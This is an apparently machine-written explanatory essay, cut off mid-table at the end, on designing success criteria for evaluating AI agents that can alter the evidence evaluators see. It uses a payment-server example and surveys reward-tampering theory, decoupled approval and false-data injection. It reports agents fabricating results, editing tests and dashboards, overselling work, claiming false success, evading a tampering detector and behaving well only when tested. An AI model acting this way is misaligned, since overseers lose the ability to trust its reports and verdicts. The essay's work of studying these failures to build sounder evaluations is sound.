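# Success criteria for evaluating AI systems that can manipulate what evaluators see

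## Outcomes, observations and the gap between them

Evaluators give an AI system a task, collect evidence of what happened, and apply a rule, called the success criterion, to turn that evidence into a verdict such as pass or fail. The criterion works only while the evidence depends on what happened. Many of the systems that companies now test can run programs, send messages and edit files during the test, including files that hold some of the evidence. Such a system can meet the criterion without producing the result the evaluator cares about. Audits of systems in daily use and investigations of incidents have the same weakness, since they also rely on logs and reports that the system may have written.

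Most of these systems are AI agents. An agent combines a language model, which is a program that produces text, with software that connects it to tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or time runs out. NIST, the US standards institute, pointed out in 2025 that the ability to execute code gives an agent many new, unintended ways to solve an evaluation task.

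### From outcome to verdict

Suppose a company's payment server sometimes charges customers twice because, when the bank is slow to answer, it treats the charge as failed and sends it again. The company assigns an AI agent to repair the server so that no customer pays twice. The company's written criteria for success are that all tests pass, the dashboard shows no duplicate charges for 24 hours, and the agent reports the fault fixed. The agent needs broad access to do the work, and that access covers the test files and the dashboard. The agent cannot reach the bank's own ledger, which records every charge.

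Agents already do this kind of work. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on diagnosing and repairing 90 faults in live test systems. The success rate for repairs ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and its underlying model.

The chain that leads to a verdict on the payment server starts with the outcome, which is the state of the world that the evaluator cares about, whether or not anyone sees it. Here the outcome is a server that takes payments and charges each order once. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

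An observation is any trace of the outcome that the evaluator receives as evidence, such as a test result, the number on the dashboard, the agent's report, or the transcript, which is the record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool results during the run. Observations already reflect human choices. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that operating data in general depend on what an organisation logs and how it defines an event. Even if nobody tampers with the dashboard, it will miss a repeat charge after 70 seconds if its designer defined a duplicate as two identical charges within a minute.

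An observation's channel is the route by which it reaches the evaluator, including every place where it can change on the way. The dashboard's channel runs from the server's log, through a query that counts duplicates, to a web page, and the agent can write to this channel. The ledger's channel runs from the bank to the company. It is independent, meaning that the evaluated system can neither alter the evidence it carries nor predict that evidence well enough to imitate it.

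The last element is the success criterion, which a scorer (a program, another model or a person) applies to the observations. The verdict is pass, fail or void. A void verdict means the evaluator draws no conclusion from the run because its evidence is untrustworthy.

A false pass is a verdict of pass when the outcome did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a function should add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A function that doubles its first number and ignores the second passes both tests.

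Conversely, a false fail is a verdict of fail when the outcome did occur. Anthropic cites an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench that found tasks asking for a script without naming a file path, even though the tests look for it at a specific one. Whether a verdict is a false fail can also depend on which outcome the evaluator cares about. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. That was a false fail if the outcome is a well-served customer, but the verdict may have been right if the outcome is an agent that keeps to the policy's purpose.

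*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the ideal as outcome validity, which means that a system gets a positive result if and only if it succeeds at the task. Both directions matter because a criterion that fails every system produces no false passes but is useless.

### Four ways to pass without the outcome

Suppose the agent switches card payments off. The tests detect no second charge, the dashboard shows no duplicates for 24 hours, and the agent reports that the fault is fixed, which is true in a narrow sense. Every observation is accurate, but the company wanted a server that takes payments, and its written criterion was only that no customer should pay twice. Meeting a badly written criterion to the letter is called specification gaming, and it can occur after training has ended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning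 Models* (2026) tests already trained models for it in eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

The agent could instead leave payments on and the fault in place, and edit the evidence. It could rewrite the test files so that they pass whatever the server does, and change the dashboard's query so that the second of two identical charges is not counted. This is measurement tampering, which means altering observations so that they show an outcome that did not occur. An agent can do it without touching the scorer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. The checking program looked for three numbers in a report file and checked that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the language model being tested, read the checking program, invented three plausible numbers and saved an empty model file. All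 the automatic checks passed, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

(Usage varies here. Roger and colleagues treat measurement tampering as one type of specification gaming, and their glossary concedes that the same act can count as reward tampering, an attack on the reward signal used in training, if the developers wrote the reward down more precisely. For someone writing a criterion, the useful question is whether the observations are still accurate, because accurate observations call for a better rule and falsified ones call for a better channel.)

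An agent can also pass an evaluation when a human judge misinterprets observations that the agent hasn't altered. Suppose the dashboard is untouched and shows three pairs of identical charges. The agent's report wrongly explains that three customers each bought the same item twice, and the engineer in charge believes it and signs off. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts an early case in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball using human ratings of its attempts. The hand hovered in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

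An agent can mislead people without planning to deceive them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong branch of the code and reported "Done", although the contribution it was supposed to update had not changed. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", meaning messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. That rate is low, but it is roughly a lower bound, because the group counted a case as severe only where the transcript alone could prove it.

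The agent can also do the job properly only while the company is checking. Its repair blocks repeat charges during the 24-hour check and then lapses. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked this way. Their software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test ended. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this case alongside one in which no human planned the deception. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence of such behaviour in AI models as preliminary. By mid-2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argued that evaluators should assume some probability that a model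 is trying to detect the test.

The bank's ledger tells these cases apart, though only for someone who reads it at the right time.

| Way of passing | Tests and dashboard | Ledger during the 24 hours | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Clean and accurate | No charges at all | No charges at all |
| Measurement tampering | Clean and false | Duplicate charges | Duplicate charges |
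| Persuading a human judge | Duplicates visible, explained away | Duplicate charges | Duplicate charges |
| Behaving well only while tested | Clean and accurate | One charge per order | Duplicate charges |

Suppose the company writes a better outcome, requiring that every completed order lead to exactly one charge under normal traffic. Switching payments off now fails at once, because it leaves orders without charges, and an unaltered dashboard can show them. The new rule does not prevent the other false successes. An agent that can edit the dashboard can make it show one charge per order as easily as it made it show no duplicates. The engineer who believed a false story about the old rule can still be misled about the new one. A repair that works only during the watched day also satisfies the new rule throughout that day.

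Telling the agent more clearly what the company wants also has little effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and judged that 57.1% of runs by seven agents were reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designer did not intend. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. The 57.1% does not show how often agents reward hack in ordinary work, since the tasks were designed to tempt them. The small effect of the wording is more worrying, and it agrees with an older result from the evaluation group METR that Rogero reproduces. On a task where agents reward hacked in 80% of runs, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

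### Why the errors favour a pass

Measurements can also be wrong when the system under test does nothing to distort them. Suppose the dashboard loses 5% of its log entries at random, and the unrepaired server makes one duplicate charge a day. The evaluator has a 5% chance of missing the charge on any one day, but only a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing all three charges over three days. A second dashboard that independently loses 5% of its entries would cut the one-day chance to 1 in 400. Observing for longer and adding instruments are the standard remedies for noise, and they work because random errors do not depend on what the evaluator is trying to detect.

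Neither remedy helps if the agent has edited the dashboard. The duplicate charge will be missing from it every day, and from the second dashboard too if the agent can write to both. Roger and colleagues reflect this in their definition of measurement tampering, which covers only cases where the measurements are robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance.

Ordinary errors can also be biased in one direction. The dashboard that counts only repeats within a minute always undercounts duplicates. An engineer can correct for this by sending a hundred known duplicates through the server and seeing how many appear, because the shortfall will be about the same next week. But an agent that recognises the engineer's test charges can let those appear and hide the other duplicates, which makes the correction useless.

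Kovařík and colleagues quantify the difference with the example of a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 jobs once deployed. The evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is bad, meaning that it sometimes writes insecure code, and deploys it only if it passes every test. If a bad assistant fails each task with a fixed probability *p*, it passes *N* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1%, passing all 1,000 tests lowers the probability that the assistant is bad to below 1 in 20,000.

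Suppose instead that the assistant chooses *p* to its own advantage but still cannot tell tests from real jobs. It gains from insecure code only if the company deploys it, so its expected gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*, which is largest at *p* = 1/(*N* + 1), or about 1 in 1,000. It then passes testing 37% of the time and, when it does, writes insecure code in about ten of the 10,000 jobs. After a clean record, the probability that the assistant is bad is roughly 27%. Doubling the number of tests would halve the damage but barely change the assistant's 37% chance of passing. If the assistant can recognise a test, it behaves perfectly in all 1,000, and the probability that it is bad remains 50% after a clean record.

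The model is deliberately simple and assumes that the evaluator notices every piece of insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues show that without this assumption, a bad assistant never needs to comply, because it can choose harmful actions that look like compliance.

"Advantage" here doesn't require the system to have desires or understanding. The system only has to behave as if it were choosing, and reinforcement learning, a common form of training, gives a reason to expect that. A model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have to compute this score, called the reward, from observations, so an attempt that repaired the server and one that falsified the test results can earn the same reward, and training then strengthens both behaviors.

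Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on example answers, exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts most of the blame on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

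When agents misreport their results, they tend to claim success where they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. Among agent designs that announce completion explicitly, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operate robots, the shares were 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. Lack of information explains only some of these false claims. A fresh judge, given only the final images the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

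*Incident-Arena* (2026) includes an experiment similar to the payment server case. It modified a database repair task by adding an outside process, beyond the agent's reach, that restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 attempts at the normal task, the agents made the repair every time and reported it correctly. In 17 attempts at the rigged task, they reported the fault resolved 11 times. Each time, the agent had tried a test write that happened to succeed in the second before the fault returned, so these reports were hasty and probably not lies. Still, every error was a failure reported as a success, never the reverse. A criterion based on the report alone would have passed all 11 attempts, while the checks on the database repair itself failed every one.

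## Theory of agents that can alter their own reward

The dashboard in the payment server case is weak evidence because the agent can write to it. Around 2011, theorists began to study this situation using idealised agents, which are mathematical rules that always select the action with the highest expected value. They asked which action such a rule would select if some actions could falsify the evidence that the value depends on.

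### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an agent a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives only the program's output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

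"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four kinds of agent with access to a "delusion box", which lets them change what they observe. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to output 1 forever. It first has to learn from experience that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to that, and *r* the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), so the agent uses the box at the latest when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). Being good at the task therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work switches by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure.

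A goal-seeking agent, which gets its value when its observations show a goal achieved, also uses the box to fake those observations. A prediction-seeking agent uses it to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because its value comes from narrowing down which environment it is in, and it has little to learn from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. In a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, they found that the reinforcement-learning agent acts just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, since the box supplies full reward for as long as that program runs.

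Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered agents that receive no reward from outside. His observation-utility agent uses a fixed function to assign a value to a whole history of actions and observations. It has no reward signal to take over, but it may still gain by falsifying its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also applies a fixed function to its observations, and it uses the delusion box, which lets it alter what it observes.

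Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that infers a model of the environment from everything it has done and observed. It computes value from the state of the world according to that model, rather than directly from its observations. In the main example, three on/off variables follow a repeating pattern with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets its value from guessing the third. It can overwrite both observations, but doing so hides the slips and doesn't improve its guesses. After 100 steps of overwritten observations, it would guess correctly only about 66% of the time.

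Hibbard showed this in two examples but did not prove it for agents in general. The designer must describe the variable that matters before the agent has learned the model that will contain it. The protection also disappears in a world without random slips, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent could learn about its true reward when the reward it observes may be wrong. They started from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1. They added a corruption function *C*, so that the agent observes *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)) instead of *R*(*s*). The true reward corresponds to the outcome and the observed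 reward to the observation. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C* turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged. The definition covers accidental faults as well as tampering.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour in the same world. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent. To prove this, they paired each world with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption function cancels the change. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t* over *t* steps, so a higher reward in one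 world means an equally lower reward in the other.

The same construction applies to a success criterion. One company might have a repaired server and an accurate dashboard, while another has a faulty server and a dashboard that the agent edited to look identical. If every observation matches, any criterion has to treat the two companies alike. A rule that passes this evidence with probability *p*, and otherwise fails it, gives the second company a false pass with probability *p* and the first a false fail with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1 however the evaluator interprets the evidence. Declaring both runs void avoids the errors, but then the real repair never counts as a success.

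An agent can perform badly even when it knows that reward corruption is rare. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues limited the number of corrupted states and made the environment easy, with many high-reward states that the agent could reach and stay in. Even then, with just two corrupted states among *n* risky ones, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose 1 − 1/*n* of the reward per step in the worst case. An agent that simply maximises the observed reward has the same worst case. The first agent does no better because it learns about each state only while it is there, so no observation from another state can contradict a high reading from a corrupted one.

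Feedback from other states can help an agent identify its true rewards. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupted, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupted, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and sees 0 and 1 both times, then those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupted.

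In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe. It can also do so by observing the reward from more than 2*q* states when at most *q* are corrupted, because most of the observations must then be correct.

For the company, the bank's ledger plays the part of the safe state, and one is enough. Without the ledger, the company would need three instruments if the agent could falsify one of them, and five if it could falsify two. The limit on *q* has to come from what the agent can reach, so each extra dashboard that it can edit also raises *q* by one. (Recovering the outcome when most of the observations may be false takes further assumptions.)

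### Two kinds of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues returned to the agent's incentives in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019). They looked for designs that leave an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, however capable it becomes.

They analysed each design with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In the payment server case, one such path runs from the agent's decision through the server's code to a clean dashboard,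 and another bypasses the server and runs through the dashboard's query.

If the diagram contains no path, the agent has no motive to interfere. A path does not prove that the agent has a motive, because an arrow marks a possible influence, which may turn out to be zero. If every path from some piece of information to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain only by making that information more informative.

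The paper distinguishes two targets for tampering, the reward function and its input. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with it by changing the program or its output, or by manipulating the human feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the input when it leaves the function intact but feeds it false information, as a self-driving car does if it exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination. Editing the company's dashboard is also input tampering, while rewriting the scorer is tampering with the function.

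The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes one diamond and two rocks towards a goal area. At each step the reward is *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *k* × (rocks in the goal area). The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they intend *d* = +1 and *k* = −1, but by mistake the agent starts with *d* = −1 and *k* = +1. A user on the agent's direct route corrects both numbers when the agent passes. Two other squares each flip one number between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. The table shows the reward per step for three plans, once the agent has delivered everything the plan includes.

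| Plan | Reward function in force at the time | Reward function at the start | Intended reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip *d* to +1, deliver everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the first column of numbers, so it tampers. Even if the tampering plan starts yielding reward ten steps later than the rocks plan, it yields more in total once the rocks plan would have yielded reward for more than 30 steps.

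The second column shows a remedy that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call current-RF optimization ("RF" stands for reward function). The agent judges all future plans by its current reward function. Flipping *d* is then worth 1 per step, while delivering only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent no longer gains by making the edit. But it still avoids the user, because a correction would stop its future self from pursuing rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, since the designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the user. A variant of this agent plans as if its reward function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or visit the flipping squares, so it takes the direct route, receives the correction and collects the diamond.

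Another approach makes the agent learn the intended reward function. A "direct learning" agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants, so it visits the user as soon as it can and then maximises the third column. If the designer misspecifies how corrections relate to intentions, the agent may dismiss a correction that was right. A "counterfactual" agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

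These guarantees hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if, for instance, outsiders can read the function, because the agent might then gain by changing it to look cooperative. Some of the designs also require that the function contain no information about how the world will develop, and most require that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the function.

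None of this stops an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function. In a second grid, the agent can stick up to four fake diamonds onto its own camera view, and an intact reward function counts them. One answer is a reward function that takes the full history of actions and observations as input, because that history includes the visit to the square that supplies the fakes. Such a function always exists if some fixed course of action reliably does the task, but the simplest version rewards only that exact course, and a designer who knew that course could program it directly. Evaluators apply the same idea when they read the transcript as well as the final result, and it works only while the transcript is complete and the agent cannot alter it.

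The other answer, following Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal real progress on the task.

### Feedback about an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of feedback from elsewhere into a training method. Its agents learn from approval, a supervisor's numerical rating of how good an action is, including its long-run effects. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives approval for it, possibly through a channel that the action has just corrupted. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and requests approval for the other, and training changes only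 the probability of the action it asked about.

Suppose an agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Ordinary training compares 1 for working with 10 for pressing, so it teaches the agent to press. With decoupled approval, the evaluator can be asked to score either action, whichever one the agent took. If the agent pressed the button, working scores 11 and pressing scores 10. If it worked, the scores are 1 and 0, so working scores 1 more than pressing in both cases.

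The proof generalises this arithmetic. Corruption adds one term to the expected training update, the average corruption times the average of ∇log π(*k*), where π(*k*) is the probability of choosing the queried action *k*. The average of ∇log π(*k*) is always zero, so the added term is zero.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

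| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows use the same learning algorithm, so the drop from 18% to 6% is due to decoupling. Most of the improvement over standard training came with approval, which gives an agent no reason to set up future chances to tamper. The results average only two training runs, and the approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was more accurate than human supervisors are likely to be.

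The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the score only when the agent asks about that same action. The method also needs accurate approval of actions that nobody carried out.

An evaluator can't use the method directly, because approval of a different repair doesn't show whether this one worked. The nearest equivalent is to install the agent's repaired code on a server the agent has never touched and measure duplicates there, so that edits to the old dashboard have no effect. The code could still recognise test charges and treat them differently, which would be the counterpart in evaluation of a self-aggrandizing action.

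### When a rule can induce real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, approached the problem with an economic model in which an agent divides limited effort among several actions. The evaluator observes only certain features, such as test scores, that the actions improve at different rates. The evaluator announces a rule that turns these features into a score, and the agent allocates its effort to maximise that score. They asked whether any rule would make the agent choose the kind of effort the evaluator wants.

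Suppose an hour of studying earns a student 2 marks on a test and 2 on homework. An hour of cheating earns 3 on the test alone, and an hour of copying earns 3 on the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If the test and homework each count for half, an hour of studying is worth 2 marks and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster.

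Now suppose an hour of studying earns only 1 mark on each. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights makes studying worthwhile, and neither does any other grading rule under which better marks never lower the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a rule can induce a given kind of effort if and only if the agent can't substitute a mix of actions that takes less total effort and makes every feature at least as good. When any such rule exists, a weighted sum of the features also induces that effort.

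If a real repair of the payment server takes ten hours, while rewriting the tests and editing the dashboard take six minutes each, the theorem implies that no rule based on the original criteria, the tests and the dashboard, can make the repair worthwhile. If the company adds the ledger and only a real repair improves it, any substitute must include the whole repair. No substitute is then quicker, and a weighted sum that gives the ledger enough weight will induce the repair. But a temporary fix also improves the ledger during the 24-hour check. If that fix takes five hours, the repair is again not worthwhile unless the company keeps reading the ledger after the check ends.

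The model assumes that the agent optimises correctly and that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. A company that had never thought of the dashboard's query would leave it out of the calculation and get the wrong answer. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not consider keeping the rule secret a robust substitute, because people can infer a rule from the decisions it produces. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) brings the model closer to a success criterion. Its agents face a pass-or-fail verdict, may not fully know the rule, and make only enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability.

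### Judging a finished system

Much of this theory is advice to designers, who choose the objective and can remove the incentive to tamper. An evaluator receives a finished system and usually doesn't know what it has learned to pursue. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the objective that training rewards, but not whether the trained system adopts it. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a system trained under good checks could still have an incentive to tamper elsewhere.

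A system with no motive to tamper can also falsify the evidence. In the apple experiment, the agent whose feedback was out of its reach gained nothing by moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. A developer's account of the training method can help an evaluator estimate how often to expect false observations, but it cannot show whether the observations from a particular run are true.

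The results about information carry over best to evaluation, because they don't depend on the agent's motives. An evaluator who sees identical observations in two situations will reach the same verdict in both, whether the agent falsified the observations deliberately or by accident. One safe source of information is enough in either case. Only half of Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to evaluation. If faking the observations takes far less effort than producing the outcome, good observations are weak evidence from any system that might be maximising its score. But a rule that would induce honest effort from a perfect optimiser guarantees nothing about a finished system that may be pursuing something else. A designer can use the ledger to make the real repair the agent's best strategy, while an evaluator can use it to check whether customers are still paying twice, even if the agent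 has tampered with everything else.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a tampering detector, which is closer to what an evaluator does. They trained a network on labelled examples and ran it on a standard agent it had not encountered, where it detected every episode with tampering. They then used the detector during training, penalising the agent and ending the episode whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

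They note that a developer could instead use a detector only to decide whether to deploy a system. This is safer, but becomes less so if the developer retrains the system after each failure and repeats the check, because the version that eventually passes may be one that the detector misses.

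## When the outcome can be recovered from falsified observations

A tampering detector is another rule applied to observations, so, like any success criterion, it works only if falsified success leaves different evidence from real success. A short statistical argument shows how different the evidence has to be.

### The limit on any criterion

An agent's policy is how it acts in each situation. Here, a policy is good if it produces the outcome and bad if it doesn't. Chance also affects what the evaluator observes, so each policy leads to a probability distribution over observations. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no observation could come from both.

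Suppose that after a real repair of the payment server, the dashboard is clean on 99% of days and shows a false duplicate on the rest because of a logging glitch. Another agent leaves the fault in place and edits the dashboard carelessly, so it is clean on only 90% of days. If the evaluator looks only at whether a day was clean, the distance between the two distributions is 0.09.

If a criterion passes the bad policy with probability at most α and fails the good one with probability at most β, then it passes the good policy with probability at least 1 − β, and the two policies' chances of passing differ by at least 1 − α − β. A void result counts as a fail here, since the real repair gets no credit. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability for any event, and passing is an event, so the distance must be at least 1 − α − β. The same limit applies to a scorer that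 decides partly by chance, because its pass rates are averages over rules that don't use chance.

An evaluator who wants both error rates at 5% needs a distance of at least 0.9. The distance for one day of the dashboard is 0.09, so the two error rates add up to at least 91%. Passing the server whenever the day is clean reaches that minimum, with 90% false passes and 1% false fails.

Observing for more days helps if the agent stays careless and the days are independent. Over 61 days, a rule that tolerates up to two days with duplicates gives a false pass 4.9% of the time and a false fail 2.3%. But an agent that imitates the good observations exactly, glitches included, keeps the distance at 0 however long the evaluator watches. Then α + β is at least 1 and no criterion does better than tossing a coin, as in the mirror-image worlds of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues.

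The limit holds for every pair of good and bad policies, so what a criterion can guarantee depends on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. A rule that catches many clumsy frauds may still miss a careful one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. If two hypotheses about a model predict the same distribution of test data, no decision rule based on that data can separate them. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Tests can still find failures and put bounds on behaviour under the tested conditions, but they can't establish what the model does under other conditions.

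### How many sensors an agent has to falsify

An evaluator can try to increase the distance by collecting more kinds of observation. Control engineers have worked out how much this helps when an adversary falsifies some of the readings.

The control centre of a power grid uses meter readings to estimate the quantities that describe the grid's state. There are usually more meters than quantities, so the centre can check whether the readings are consistent. It calculates what the meters should show if its estimate is right, and raises an alarm if the actual readings are too far from that. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) models the readings as *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the state, *H* describes how the state affects the meters, and *e* is ordinary error. If an adversary adds *Hc* to the readings, for some *c*, they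 change exactly as they would if the state had changed by *c*. The gap between the actual and expected readings stays the same, so no alarm sounds and the estimate is wrong by *c*.

Liu and colleagues also proved that such false data always exist once the adversary controls more than *m* − *n* meters. Suppose the payment company keeps separate logs of orders, duplicate charges and all charges, and checks that the first two counts add up to the third. These are three readings of two quantities, so *m* − *n* is 1. An agent that can edit only one log will break the sum if it changes the count, but an agent that can edit two can always change both counts and keep the sum right. If one of the two is the duplicates log, the agent can hide the duplicates. If it controls only the orders log and the log of all charges, it can falsify the number of orders, but the number of duplicates remains correct.

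An agent that passes the threshold can always introduce some unnoticeable error, though perhaps not the one it needs. Staying below the threshold does not rule such errors out. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, setting one chosen quantity to a false value required tampering with only 10 meters in most cases.

Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which power companies guard closely. They also use a simplified linear model of the grid and point out that experienced operators may notice something odd. The knowledge requirement gives less protection against an AI agent that maintains the server, because the agent may have read the code that computes the totals.

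Detecting that some readings are false is easier than recovering the truth from them. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied when an observer can recover the truth. In their setup, *p* sensors measure a system that changes over time according to a known linear rule. An adversary controls a fixed set of up to *q* sensors and can make them report anything.

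Recovery is impossible if two different states can explain the same readings, each on the assumption that at most *q* sensors are false. This happens whenever two states would produce different readings on 2*q* sensors or fewer. The adversary can then alter half of those sensors to match the wrong state, and the observer can't tell which half is false. Recovery therefore requires any two states to differ on more than 2*q* sensors, and since there are only *p* sensors, *q* must be less than *p*/2. Fawzi and colleagues showed that in almost all linear systems, the state can be recovered for any *q* below this limit, which is the same majority rule that applied to corrupted rewards. Observing for longer raises the number of false sensors that can be tolerated, but only until the number of time steps equals the number of state variables.

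Suppose the unrepaired server has made three duplicate charges, and five counters each measure duplicate charges directly. The agent falsifies some of the counters so that they read zero. The company can accept the majority reading, or it can void the run unless all five counters match.

| Falsified counters | Readings | Verdict by majority | Verdict if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Fail | Fail |
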